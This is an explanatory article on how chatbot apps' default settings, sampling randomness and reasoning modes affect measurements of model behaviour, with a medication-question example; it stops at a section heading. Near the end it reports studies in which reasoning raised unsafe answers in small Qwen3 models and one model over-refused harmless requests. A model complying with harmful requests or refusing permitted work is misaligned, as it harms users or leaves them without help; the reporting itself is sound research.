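# Do chatbot apps at their default settings give representative measurements of model behaviour?

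## What does a question typed into a chatbot app test?

A chatbot app is a consumer product, on a website or a phone, through which people hold written conversations with a language model. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Journalists and researchers also do a good deal of informal testing in these apps. They type a question, leave the settings unchanged, and report the answer as a fact about the AI. This method costs almost nothing, needs no programming, and resembles what the public does, but it is less clear what the answer measures.

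The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces more text. The chat app is the product that a company builds around a model, with accounts, menus, hidden instructions and filters. The API (application programming interface) lets developers' programs send text to a model and set some of its parameters directly. A test "at default settings" uses whatever model, mode and options the chat app gives a user who changes nothing.

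People tend to call all three by the model's name, and the companies' naming encourages this. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for everyday chats and offered it only in the Chat part of ChatGPT. A different version with the same name continued to run Work and Codex, the company's tools for office tasks and programming. The same happened in November with GPT-6.2 Sol. The rating firm Artificial Analysis gave that model 57 points on its general index, against a median of 44 for comparable models. But unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) points out that the score belongs to the API version at its "Max" setting. Someone who looks up the score of the "GPT-6.2" in the app's menu will therefore find the score of a different, closely related version.

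### From the message box to the screen

Suppose someone types, "I started a new blood pressure tablet last week and now I get dizzy when I stand up. Should I stop taking it?" The message passes through several layers before an answer appears, and each can change the answer.

When someone sends a question, the company's servers first check which plan the person pays for, if any. The plan limits which models can answer. Software called a router may then select a model or reasoning mode for each message. According to 9to5Mac, the defining feature of GPT-5 when OpenAI launched it in August 2025 was automatic routing, which let ChatGPT answer at once or reason for longer, depending on the request. Wang and colleagues warn that platforms may also send different accounts, sessions or single requests to different variants of a model without disclosing it. They ran all their tests from one network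 and used one subscription tier per company, but still could not rule out that a company was trying out variants on some of their accounts.

Next the app assembles the text that the model will receive. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains the company's instructions and which users ordinarily don't see. The person's own saved instructions may follow, along with notes the app has kept from earlier conversations (its memory) and any previous turns of the current chat. The question about the tablet comes last. If the memory includes a remark from March about a heart condition, the model is responding to more than the question on the screen.

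The model then writes its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece and the software draws one, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable pieces. In a reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes at length, before replying. It may also call tools. Web search is the tool that matters most for a medical question, because an answer drawn from a current drug leaflet and an answer drawn from what the model retained from training are different kinds of evidence about the model.

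Safety checks run alongside the model. OpenAI describes protections trained into GPT-5.6, as well as real-time checks and monitoring, in its help pages, and acknowledges that these occasionally affect legitimate requests. A refusal in the app can therefore come from the model or from a separate filter, and the user usually can't tell which.

The last layer is display, which is easy to overlook. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has been able to answer with diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements as well as text. It can also begin to answer while still reasoning or searching and add findings afterwards, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A tester who copies the first paragraph as soon as it appears may record a claim that the finished answer qualifies.

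Who can see or change these layers differs a good deal between the app and the API:

| Layer | Person using the app | Developer using the API | Beyond both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and routing | Chooses a plan and, on some plans, a model | Names a model in each request | Undisclosed assignment to variants |
| System prompt | Ordinarily cannot see or edit it | Writes one or leaves it out | The exact text in use in the app |
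| Saved instructions and memory | Can edit them or switch them off | Sends such material only by choice | Signals such as session tokens and browser details |
| Sampling (temperature and the like) | No control | Can set it where the model allows | The values the app uses |
| Reasoning | A button or slider, depending on the plan | An effort level or a budget of text | How the app's labels correspond to API levels |
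| Tools | Can switch off some | Attaches tools or does not | The app's rules for when to use them |
| Safety checks | No general switch | Can add checks, but not remove all of the company's | The rules and thresholds |
| Display | Can reduce visual elements | Receives raw text | Processing between model and screen |

The audit by Wang and colleagues shows what a careful outsider can and cannot control. They opened new accounts, turned off chat history and memory, and started each trial in a clean browser profile and each question in a new chat. They switched off all tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They found no way to switch off web search in Gemini, so they added a sentence before the question asking the model not to use it, though the model could still have searched. They had only publicly circulating copies of the system prompts, which may have been incomplete or out of date. They also could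 not confirm that the app and the API were running the same network, because companies generally don't reveal which version produced a given reply, so they matched the two by product name and documentation.

A developer using the API has more control over what the model is asked, and knows more about it, but is testing the model without layers that every app user encounters. The same audit found that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Someone typing into the app tests the model with all the layers in place but can't tell what most of them contain.

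### The defaults in force in late 2026

"Default settings" sounds like one condition. In ChatGPT in November 2026 it was several.

Free users, and those on the low-priced Go plan, get a model from the Luna line, the fastest and cheapest of OpenAI's families. According to the release notes, both plans have had GPT-6 Luna since 8 October 2026, but an OpenAI help article, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna on 27 November. The release notes are probably right, because OpenAI dated that entry and Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a further update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October for Free, Go and logged-out users. The help article's wording, that GPT-5.6 Luna "is becoming" the default, matches OpenAI's August announcement and appears outdated. A tester who used that article in late November to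 identify the model they had just tested would quite likely have recorded the wrong one.

A free user who changes nothing gets the "Instant" level, meant for quick everyday answers. Since August there has also been a Think button, which makes the model spend more time on harder questions, as Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT’s latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026) explains. According to OpenAI, the same model, Luna, answers whether or not the user presses the button.

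Paying users have a slider whose positions, according to the help article of 27 November, are Instant, Medium (standard thinking), High (extended thinking), Extra High and Pro. Plus subscribers can go as far as High, while the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans include every level. From 7 October, Instant through Extra High used GPT-6 Sol, and the Pro position used the larger GPT-6 Astra. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that on 23 November OpenAI began to replace GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.2 in the Chat tab, for the paid plans only. The update did not change the Pro position. Because the rollout was gradual, two Plus subscribers who had both left their settings untouched could have been using different models that week.

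A paying user's untouched setting may not be a default in the ordinary sense either. When GPT-6 arrived, accounts that had been following the latest model moved to it and kept their existing thinking level, so a long-standing subscriber who leaves the slider alone may still be using a level they chose months earlier. Business workspaces also have a setting called "Higher intelligence", which controls whether ChatGPT automatically reasons for longer when the slider is set to Instant, so an "Instant" answer there may have involved reasoning. The web version on Plus and Pro has no such setting.

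Usage limits can also change the model partway through a test. OpenAI's help article says that ChatGPT may continue with another available model once someone reaches a thinking limit, and Infobae reports that Plus and Pro subscribers who run out of GPT-6 messages are switched to the updated Luna. A tester who pastes in two hundred questions in a row could start on one model and finish on another, even though no visible setting has changed.

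In their audit from March to May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the paid Claude Pro plan. On Google's AI Pro plan, they tested only Gemini 3 Flash, in two modes called Fast and Thinking. The closest API equivalents they could find were the same model with its thinking level set to "low" and "high" respectively. If that match is right, Fast mode still did some reasoning, but little. They did not test the free plans, and a list of models from the spring doesn't reliably show what either app gave people in November. Anyone testing these apps has to record the model and mode on the day of the test.

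A record that reads only "asked ChatGPT, default settings, November 2026" does not show which model answered or how much it reasoned. Adding the subscription plan and the exact date narrows the possibilities a good deal but does not reduce them to one.

### Representative of what?

A sample can be called representative only once someone names the population it represents. Critics and defenders of default-settings tests often talk past each other because they do not say which population they mean. Wang and colleagues borrow a useful division from psychology, where researchers ask whether a test's content, task and context each resemble the situation the test is supposed to predict. They use the term "context validity" for whether a measurement taken in one environment holds in another. Realistic questions do not guarantee context validity, because a tester can copy the question about the tablet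 word for word from a real patient and still put it to a version of the model that the patient does not use, under conditions the patient never meets.

A tester might want the result to represent any of three things. The first is what typical users get when they ask this sort of question. The second is how the model's answer varies with its settings for reasoning, instructions, memory, tools and temperature. The third is the model's extremes, which include its best achievable performance and its worst or rarest behaviour.

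Let *s* be a complete description of the settings, *s*₀ the default settings, and *m*(*s*) the average score of the answers to a given question under settings *s*. Repeating the question at the default settings estimates only *m*(*s*₀).

The typical user's experience is a weighted average, the sum of *w*(*s*) × *m*(*s*) over all settings, where *w*(*s*) is the share of real conversations that take place under *s* and *m*(*s*) is the score under *s*. The default test approximates this average if nearly everyone leaves the settings alone or if the settings barely affect the score. Both conditions can be checked. The default settings tested, *s*₀, must also match the defaults that the users in question had on their plan during the week in question.

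If *m*(*s*) is a model's behaviour at settings *s*, a question typed into a chatbot app at its default settings measures *m* at only one value of *s*. Repeating the question a thousand times makes that measurement very precise but gives no information about the model's behaviour at other settings.

Asking a few questions at default settings can miss both a model's best performance and its rare bad behaviour. The best performance is the highest value of *m*(*s*) when the tester can also rewrite the question and supply tools. There is no particular reason to expect the default to be near it, since companies also choose defaults for speed and cost. Rare bad behaviour appears in single answers, and averages hide it. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, a tester who asks twenty times has about a 2% chance of seeing one. A 95% chance takes roughly three thousand attempts, and even those would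 cover only the dangerous answers that occur at default settings.

Suppose a tester types the question about the blood pressure tablet ten times into a new free ChatGPT account on 5 November 2026. All ten answers advise against stopping the tablet without speaking to the prescriber, and list symptoms that need urgent care.

This is quite good evidence about what free users were getting that week. But a new account has no memory, while a real patient may have months of chats behind the question, or may have connected health records to the app. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Infobae reports that the update of 29 October cut the average length of GPT-6 Luna's answers to a set of health questions from 3,361 characters to 2,970. On HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of answers to health questions, the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on a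 harder selection of questions. OpenAI's safety document for the update also shows more factual errors on all six measures. Somebody who ran the same ten trials on 28 October would have tested the previous version under the same label, and could easily have got a slightly different result without either tester having made a mistake.

The ten answers count as only one observation of how the model behaves across its settings. They don't show whether Luna says the same after the user presses the Think button, with web search off, or when the saved instructions ask for short answers without warnings. The last case is particularly important because a terse answer may well omit the sentence about urgent symptoms. The answers also don't apply to Plus subscribers, who had GPT-6 Sol.

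A few questions typed into a chatbot app reveal little about a model's best or worst behaviour. A hospital that wants to know how good AI advice on medication can be learns almost nothing from a free account set to Instant, with no patient history and no instruction to consult a drug reference. A bad result there would not show that the technology is unfit for the job. A regulator worried about harm needs to know how often the advice is dangerous, and ten good answers do not rule out a rate of one in a hundred. At that rate, ten answers in a row would all be safe about nine times in ten. Across a very large number of users, the same rate would mean a great many people wrongly told to stop taking their tablets.

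## How much do answers vary when no setting is changed?

Someone who asks a chat app the same question in ten new chats will rarely get the same wording twice. Most of this variation comes from randomness that companies add on purpose, and some comes from how their servers do arithmetic. The wording usually varies much more than the substance, so a tester has to decide whether to count differences in wording or in substance.

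### How the software picks each word

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Suppose an answer to the blood pressure question has reached "Before you change anything, call your", and the only possible continuations are "doctor" with a score of 2, "pharmacist" with 1 and "clinic" with 0.

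A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add to 1. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, and a temperature above 1 narrows them.

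| Temperature | "doctor" (score 2) | "pharmacist" (score 1) | "clinic" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 29% | 15% |

At a temperature of 1, the random draw therefore produces "doctor" about two times out of three.

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent formula, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 therefore leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Very high temperatures make all tokens almost equally likely, while temperatures near 0 give nearly all the probability to the most likely token. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

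Many systems also use a cut-off called top-p. The software keeps tokens, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, "doctor" and "pharmacist" together reach 91%, so the software discards "clinic" and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. The cut-off matters more with a real vocabulary, where thousands of very unlikely tokens can together have a noticeable chance of sending a sentence off course.

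Each token the model draws becomes part of the text it reads before drawing the next. If it draws "pharmacist", the next sentence may well be about interactions with other medicines, whereas "doctor" may lead to advice about booking an appointment. Once two answers differ, nothing brings their wording back together. If two runs have a 99% chance of matching at each token, they have a 37% chance of still being identical after 100 tokens and a 5% chance after 300, which is a few short paragraphs.

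The two answers may still agree on the main point, whether to stop taking the tablet. The probability of a recommendation is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that make it. That sum can be close to 1 even when each text is very unlikely.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

The same question often produces different text even with the temperature at 0, when there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the main cause to the way servers group requests.

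Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

The rounding in one person's answer depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A server processes users' requests together in batches, and batch size depends on traffic. The fastest way to split up the sums is different for small and large batches, so the order of addition changes with the batch, which changes the rounding. A common explanation was that the many parts of a graphics processor finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order. That would not explain why Thinking Machines Lab got exactly the same result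 each time when it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from developers of open-source software for running models, also attributes the variation to changes in batch size.

These differences are tiny and usually have no effect, because the most likely token is well ahead of the next. When two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is chosen. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching word for word.

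All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are right. A tester scoring the birthplace would have recorded no variation, but one comparing texts would have called the model highly unstable.

The lab then rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. LMSYS has since built a deterministic mode into its software. Both fixes help researchers who run a model on their own machines, but not people using ChatGPT.

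### Fewer models let anyone set the temperature

Researchers have often set the temperature to 0 to make a test easier to repeat, but many current models no longer allow this, even through the API. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so developers can't adjust sampling for the last two. The restriction goes back at least to GPT-5. A thread in OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and permits only the default of 1.

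Anthropic has also restricted temperature on some newer models. Its API returns an error if a developer sends Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8 a non-default temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also reject the setting, though the older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts it. Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* lists the temperature of Kimi K2.6 as fixed. The company's earlier models have adjustable temperatures, with defaults of 0.0, 0.6 or 1.0 depending on the series. Two developers who both kept the default could therefore have tested different Kimi models, one at 0.0 with no random draw and the other at 1.0 with the full spread of possible answers.

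All of these documents describe the API. Anthropic's *Messages*, a reference page for developers, gives a default temperature of 1.0 and states that results will not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. That default applies to developers' requests, and Anthropic could use another value in the Claude app. A tester who reports "temperature 1.0" for an app test is guessing unless the company has stated the app's value.

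Tests at default settings are somewhat more representative now that outside users can't change the temperature of some models. When developers could choose any temperature, an app test covered only one of the temperatures in use. Answers from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 4.8 still vary randomly at the temperature the company has fixed, and a tester can measure that variation by repeating the question.

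### What temperature changes

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 seems to make little difference to the average score on factual recall. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked four models 1,094 questions about little-known matters at both temperatures, with everything else held fixed. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Qwen3.6's share, for example, was 16.0% at a temperature of 1 and 15.8% at 0.

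This is good evidence that a benchmark average is robust within that range, but weaker evidence about any single question. The study's statistical test compares how many questions went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right, so it detects only a net shift. Quite a few questions could have flipped in each direction and cancelled out.

Higher temperatures can reduce accuracy more, particularly in long calculations. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, found that accuracy in mathematics falls because sampling picks wrong tokens at sensitive positions. An unusual word is harmless in most places, but a wrong digit or sign can make everything after it wrong. They used a small classifier to estimate the risk at each position and switch to the top-scoring token where the risk is high. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports that accuracy similarly fell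 as variety rose on a set of science questions, but it tested Llama2-7b, a small model from 2023, so the result tells us little about the size of the effect in current models.

Temperature affects the variety of answers much more reliably than it affects their accuracy. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 15 answers to each prompt at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and found more variety as the temperature rose. Having the model reason in a mixture of languages also increased variety, producing about as much at a temperature of 1.0 as reasoning in English did at 2.0.

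Some of the extra variety in open-ended text is only a difference in form. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) had models give numerical ratings in a study of cultural norms about emotion. Raising the temperature mostly made the answers longer and less likely to follow the requested format, while the ratings stayed largely stable. One model, Phi, became so wordy at high temperatures that it stopped giving ratings, and the researchers could not complete that part of the analysis. A tester who drops unusable answers like these without reporting it will have a biased sample.

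Randomness in a model's sampling does not reproduce the variety of human opinion either. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) asked Phi-3 to answer survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. Its answers stayed too uniform even at high temperatures. The researchers chose a temperature of 0.9 as a compromise, because a higher one would have produced more invalid responses. Asking a chatbot the same survey question a hundred times therefore measures how much the chatbot's own answers vary, and there is no reason to expect the answers of a hundred people to vary by the same amount.

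Temperature matters most when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose a model choosing a one-word answer gives "yes" a score of 1.0 and "no" a score of 0.8. It produces "yes" 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, 60% at 0.5, and every time at 0, apart from the rounding effects described above. A tester working at 0 might therefore report a firm position when the model is close to evenly split. Temperature would hardly matter if the scores were 5 and 0, because the model would produce "yes" 99% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 1.5.

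When a model gets several attempts at a question and only one has to succeed, variety between attempts helps, which slightly changes the choice of temperature. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) studied the chance that at least one of *K* attempts is correct. The best temperature differed from question to question, and hard questions were less likely to share a best temperature. However, an ideal mixture of temperatures usually brought only modest gains over a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts.

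### What one run can support

A single answer shows that the model can produce that answer under those conditions. It gives very little idea of how often. If a model gives one verdict with probability *p* and the opposite verdict otherwise, two independent runs agree when both give the first or both give the second. The chance of agreement is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

At *p* = 0.9, the chance that two answers agree is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Two careful testers who each ask once will contradict each other almost one time in five, even though the model gives the same verdict 90% of the time. At *p* = 0.5 they agree half the time. The formula gives the same result for 0.9 and 0.1, so high agreement shows consistency but doesn't show whether the answer is right.

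Wang and colleagues measured this test–retest agreement in their audit of seven systems. Repeated runs of the same question got the same score 94.8% of the time in the apps and 96.9% of the time through the API. The app figure could mean that every question is equally unstable, with a *p* of about 0.97, in which case a single run would be fairly trustworthy. It could also mean that nine questions in ten always get the same score and the tenth gets either of two scores with equal probability.

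Answers probably vary more on some questions than on others. For GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which person or thing a sentence refers to, the app's agreement was 18.4 points lower than the API's, compared with an average gap of 2.1 points. Someone who asks a question once in the app can't tell whether the answer is stable. The simplest check is to ask it again in a new chat. Asking again in the same chat isn't an independent run, because the model's input then includes its first answer.

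To estimate *p* itself, the tester needs more runs. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured percentage, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* independent runs:

| True rate | 20 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 11.2 points | 3.5 points |

Ten times as many runs cut the error only by a factor of about three. If a verdict appears in 18 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 70% to 97%. With 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish a model that nearly always gives a warning from one that gives it half the time, but not a model that gives it 90% of the time from one that gives it 80% of the time. Measuring rare behaviours requires far more runs.

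### Why repetition does not replace more questions

Running the blood pressure question two hundred times would give a precise figure for that question, but it wouldn't show how the same app handles a missed insulin dose or a parent asking about a child's fever. If a tester wants to describe the app's medical advice in general, differences between questions usually matter more than differences between runs.

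Suppose a model's success rate averages 70% over all the questions of interest, with a standard deviation of 30 points from one question to another. Let *Q* be the number of questions and *k* the number of runs of each. The squared standard error of the overall average is then

0.09/*Q* + 0.12/(*Q* × *k*)

The first term is the squared spread between questions (0.3²) divided by the number of questions. The second comes from the random draw within each question, where 0.12 is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). More runs shrink only the second term. A tester with 200 messages to spend could use them in several ways:

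| How the tester spends 200 messages | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 question, 200 runs | 30 points |
| 20 questions, 10 runs each | 7.1 points |
| 100 questions, 2 runs each | 3.9 points |
| 200 questions, 1 run each | 3.2 points |

Asking the single question once would give an error of 46 points, so the other 199 runs in the first row cut the error by about a third. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the choice of question, which more runs can't reduce. Asking 200 different questions gives the best estimate of the average but doesn't show which answers are unstable. Asking 100 questions twice each is almost as precise and also measures agreement between runs, so it is probably the better use of the messages for most informal tests. All four calculations assume that the tester drew the questions at random from the kind people really ask. If the tester instead picked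 questions that looked likely to make the model fail, the standard error applies only to the average for that kind of question.

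## What changes when reasoning is switched on?

Repeating a question many times still tests the model at only one reasoning setting. Pressing Think in the free version of ChatGPT, or moving the slider in the paid version, changes the distribution of answers. The size of the change depends heavily on the behaviour being measured. Reasoning can add ten points or more to a score on science questions but leave spiritual advice almost unchanged.

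### What the setting does

A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If it has to give the product of 17 and 24 immediately, it must compute the answer within a token or two. In a reasoning mode, it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, and those lines are then part of its input when it writes 408. The model generates these extra tokens the same way as any other text, but apps usually hide them or show only a summary.

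With reasoning off, the model draws an answer *a* to a question *q* directly. With reasoning on, it first draws a reasoning text *r*, so the probability of each answer is

*P*(*a* given *q*) = Σᵣ *P*(*r* given *q*) × *P*(*a* given *q* and *r*)

The sum covers every reasoning text the model might write, so reasoning makes a difference only when the likely texts lead to a different answer from the one the model would give immediately. This often happens in arithmetic. It may not happen with the question about the blood pressure tablet, since a model that works through the risks of stopping suddenly will probably advise calling the prescriber, and may well have given the same advice without reasoning.

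Many current models can work in either mode with the same weights, the numbers set during training. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), developers typically add a short marker to the prompt that asks for reasoning or for none, and train the model to respond to it. The whole network still runs with reasoning off, but the model has learned to write less working, which it does not always do. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B scored 63% with reasoning on, writing 11,394 tokens per answer on average. With reasoning off, it scored 24% and still wrote 4,062 tokens, which is several pages. Comparing the two modes of such a model therefore probably understates the difference between reasoning and none at all.

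Effort levels give finer control over reasoning than an on/off switch. A developer asks for low, medium or high effort, or sets a maximum number of reasoning tokens, and the model generally writes more at higher levels. The labels have no common unit, so "high" at one company may not match "high" at another. A score measured at one level, like the "Max" score of GPT-6.2 Sol, could differ greatly from the same model's score with little reasoning. Qwen3-8B's scores on the competition problems differed by 39 points between the two modes.

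### More reasoning or a different model?

The last step on ChatGPT's slider, from Extra High to Pro, switches to a larger model. A tester who compares those two settings therefore can't attribute the difference to more thinking alone.

Published research often has the same problem. Many studies compare a reasoning model with another model that answers directly, but the two may also differ in size, training data and release date. Others tell one model either to reason step by step or to answer immediately. That keeps the weights fixed, but it tests a prompt instruction, not the mode that an app's button selects. The best evidence comes from switching the built-in reasoning mode on and off in the same model.

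Sampling settings may also change when reasoning is switched on. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran Qwen3 32B at a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning and 0.7 without, and used a higher top-p cut-off with reasoning. Differences this small probably have little effect on an average, but they could affect an answer that was nearly tied with another.

### Accuracy

Reasoning usually raises accuracy, but false information in the prompt can remove most of the gain. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B on 6,828 multiple-choice science and language questions, with reasoning on and off. The models answered every question alone and then again with short background statements above it. Some statements were helpful, some were irrelevant, and some contradicted the correct explanation.

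One question was which figure of speech is used in the remark that nobody goes to a certain restaurant any more because it is too crowded. The right answer is "paradox". A misleading statement for that question was that a paradox is an exaggeration for effect, such as saying you are hungry enough to eat a horse.

| Statements above the question | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Hunyuan-7B, off | Hunyuan-7B, on |
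|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| Two helpful | 90.6% | 96.9% | 80.7% | 91.6% |
| Two irrelevant | 86.2% | 94.9% | 73.0% | 82.5% |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| Two misleading | 74.9% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 62.5% |

With no statements, reasoning raised Qwen's score by 9.9 points and Hunyuan's by 13.0. With two misleading statements, it raised Qwen's score by 2.2 points and lowered Hunyuan's by 1.1.

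Zhao and colleagues describe the reasoning mode as a double-edged sword that amplifies the damage from misinformation. This is correct when each mode is compared with its own starting accuracy. Two misleading statements lowered Qwen's accuracy by 19.2 points with reasoning on and 11.5 with it off, and Hunyuan's by 20.6 and 6.5. Accuracy fell further with reasoning on partly because that mode had more correct answers to lose. But a user choosing between the modes cares about the final accuracy, and the reasoning mode was more accurate in 25 of the 26 comparisons in the study.

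The result matters for chat apps because web search puts other people's text into the prompt. A benchmark of clean questions probably overstates how much Think or High helps when the model relies on poor web pages.

Reasoning also changed answers in both directions, which the averages do not show. On the plain questions, it turned 20.5% of Hunyuan's answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong, so more than a quarter of the verdicts changed while the average rose by only 13 points. For Qwen the figures were 10.9% and 1.1%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues read the cases where a correct answer had become wrong and found that the model had often fixed on a minor detail or applied a rule where it was not relevant.

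Longer, more hesitant reasoning is not necessarily better. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,282 responses from 15 small models, comparing "thinking" versions with ordinary versions from the same families. The versions have different weights, so the comparison includes the effects of training. The thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, against 3–15% for the others, and expressed doubt in 25–85%, against 4–28%. Among text-only models, responses that expressed doubt were 13.9 percentage points less likely to be correct than responses that didn't. A model is likely to express more doubt on harder questions, so this gap doesn't show that doubt causes errors. When the researchers compared repeated answers to the same question, doubt made almost no difference to accuracy for the thinking model.

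Confidence that matched the quality of the reasoning was much more strongly associated with success. Text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when their confidence matched their reasoning and 20.0% of the time when it didn't. That gap is hard to trust because the model that labelled the responses had access to the correct answers, so its confidence labels may partly reflect whether each answer was right.

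The study also found that reasoning models did worse on one kind of task. On a mathematics test, they still reached the right answer in 40.8% of cases where at least one mistake was detected in the working, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On a logical reasoning test, the figures were 11.1% for reasoning models and 24.5% for ordinary models. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that many of the logic questions can be answered by quickly recognising the form of the argument, so extended working helps less.

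### Refusals and unsafe answers

Extra reasoning might be expected to make a model more careful with dangerous requests. In the small Qwen3 models it did the opposite. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often four sizes of Qwen3 gave unsafe answers, using the same weights, numerical precision and limit on output length in both modes of each model:

| Size of Qwen3 model (parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
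|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increases were statistically significant for the three smaller models and borderline for the largest (*p* = 0.0535). Model size made a bigger difference than mode, since going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters roughly halved the unsafe rate in both modes.

The increase was larger, between 5.2 and 13.4 points, when the researchers also counted unsafe material in the reasoning text. An app that hides the reasoning keeps some of that material from its users, but also from anyone testing the model through the app.

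*SafeRBench* (2025) switched reasoning on and off in a wider range of Qwen3 models and found a less regular pattern. Reasoning increased risk in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion). With reasoning on, models of intermediate size refused more often, and any harmful instructions they gave were less usable. If the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models count as intermediate, the two studies found effects in opposite directions. They used different prompts and scoring methods, so both could be right about what they measured. Neither is a sound basis for predicting the effect of the Think button in a commercial app.

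A model can become safer on one set of questions by refusing more of everything. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) therefore looked at both harmful requests, which models should refuse, and harmless ones, which they should answer. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be harmless, for example. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to answer too much, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse too much. No model improved consistently on both kinds of request.

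Qwen3-8B complies more readily with both harmful and harmless requests when reasoning is switched on. A tester who tried only harmful requests would therefore conclude that reasoning made the model less safe, while one who tried only harmless requests would find it more helpful.

Between 70% and 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set, received the same label of refusal or compliance with reasoning on or off. This fits the idea that many requests are so clearly acceptable or unacceptable that a model can classify them without deliberation. The remaining 3% to 30% probably include many of the borderline requests that interest testers most.

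### Giving way to the user

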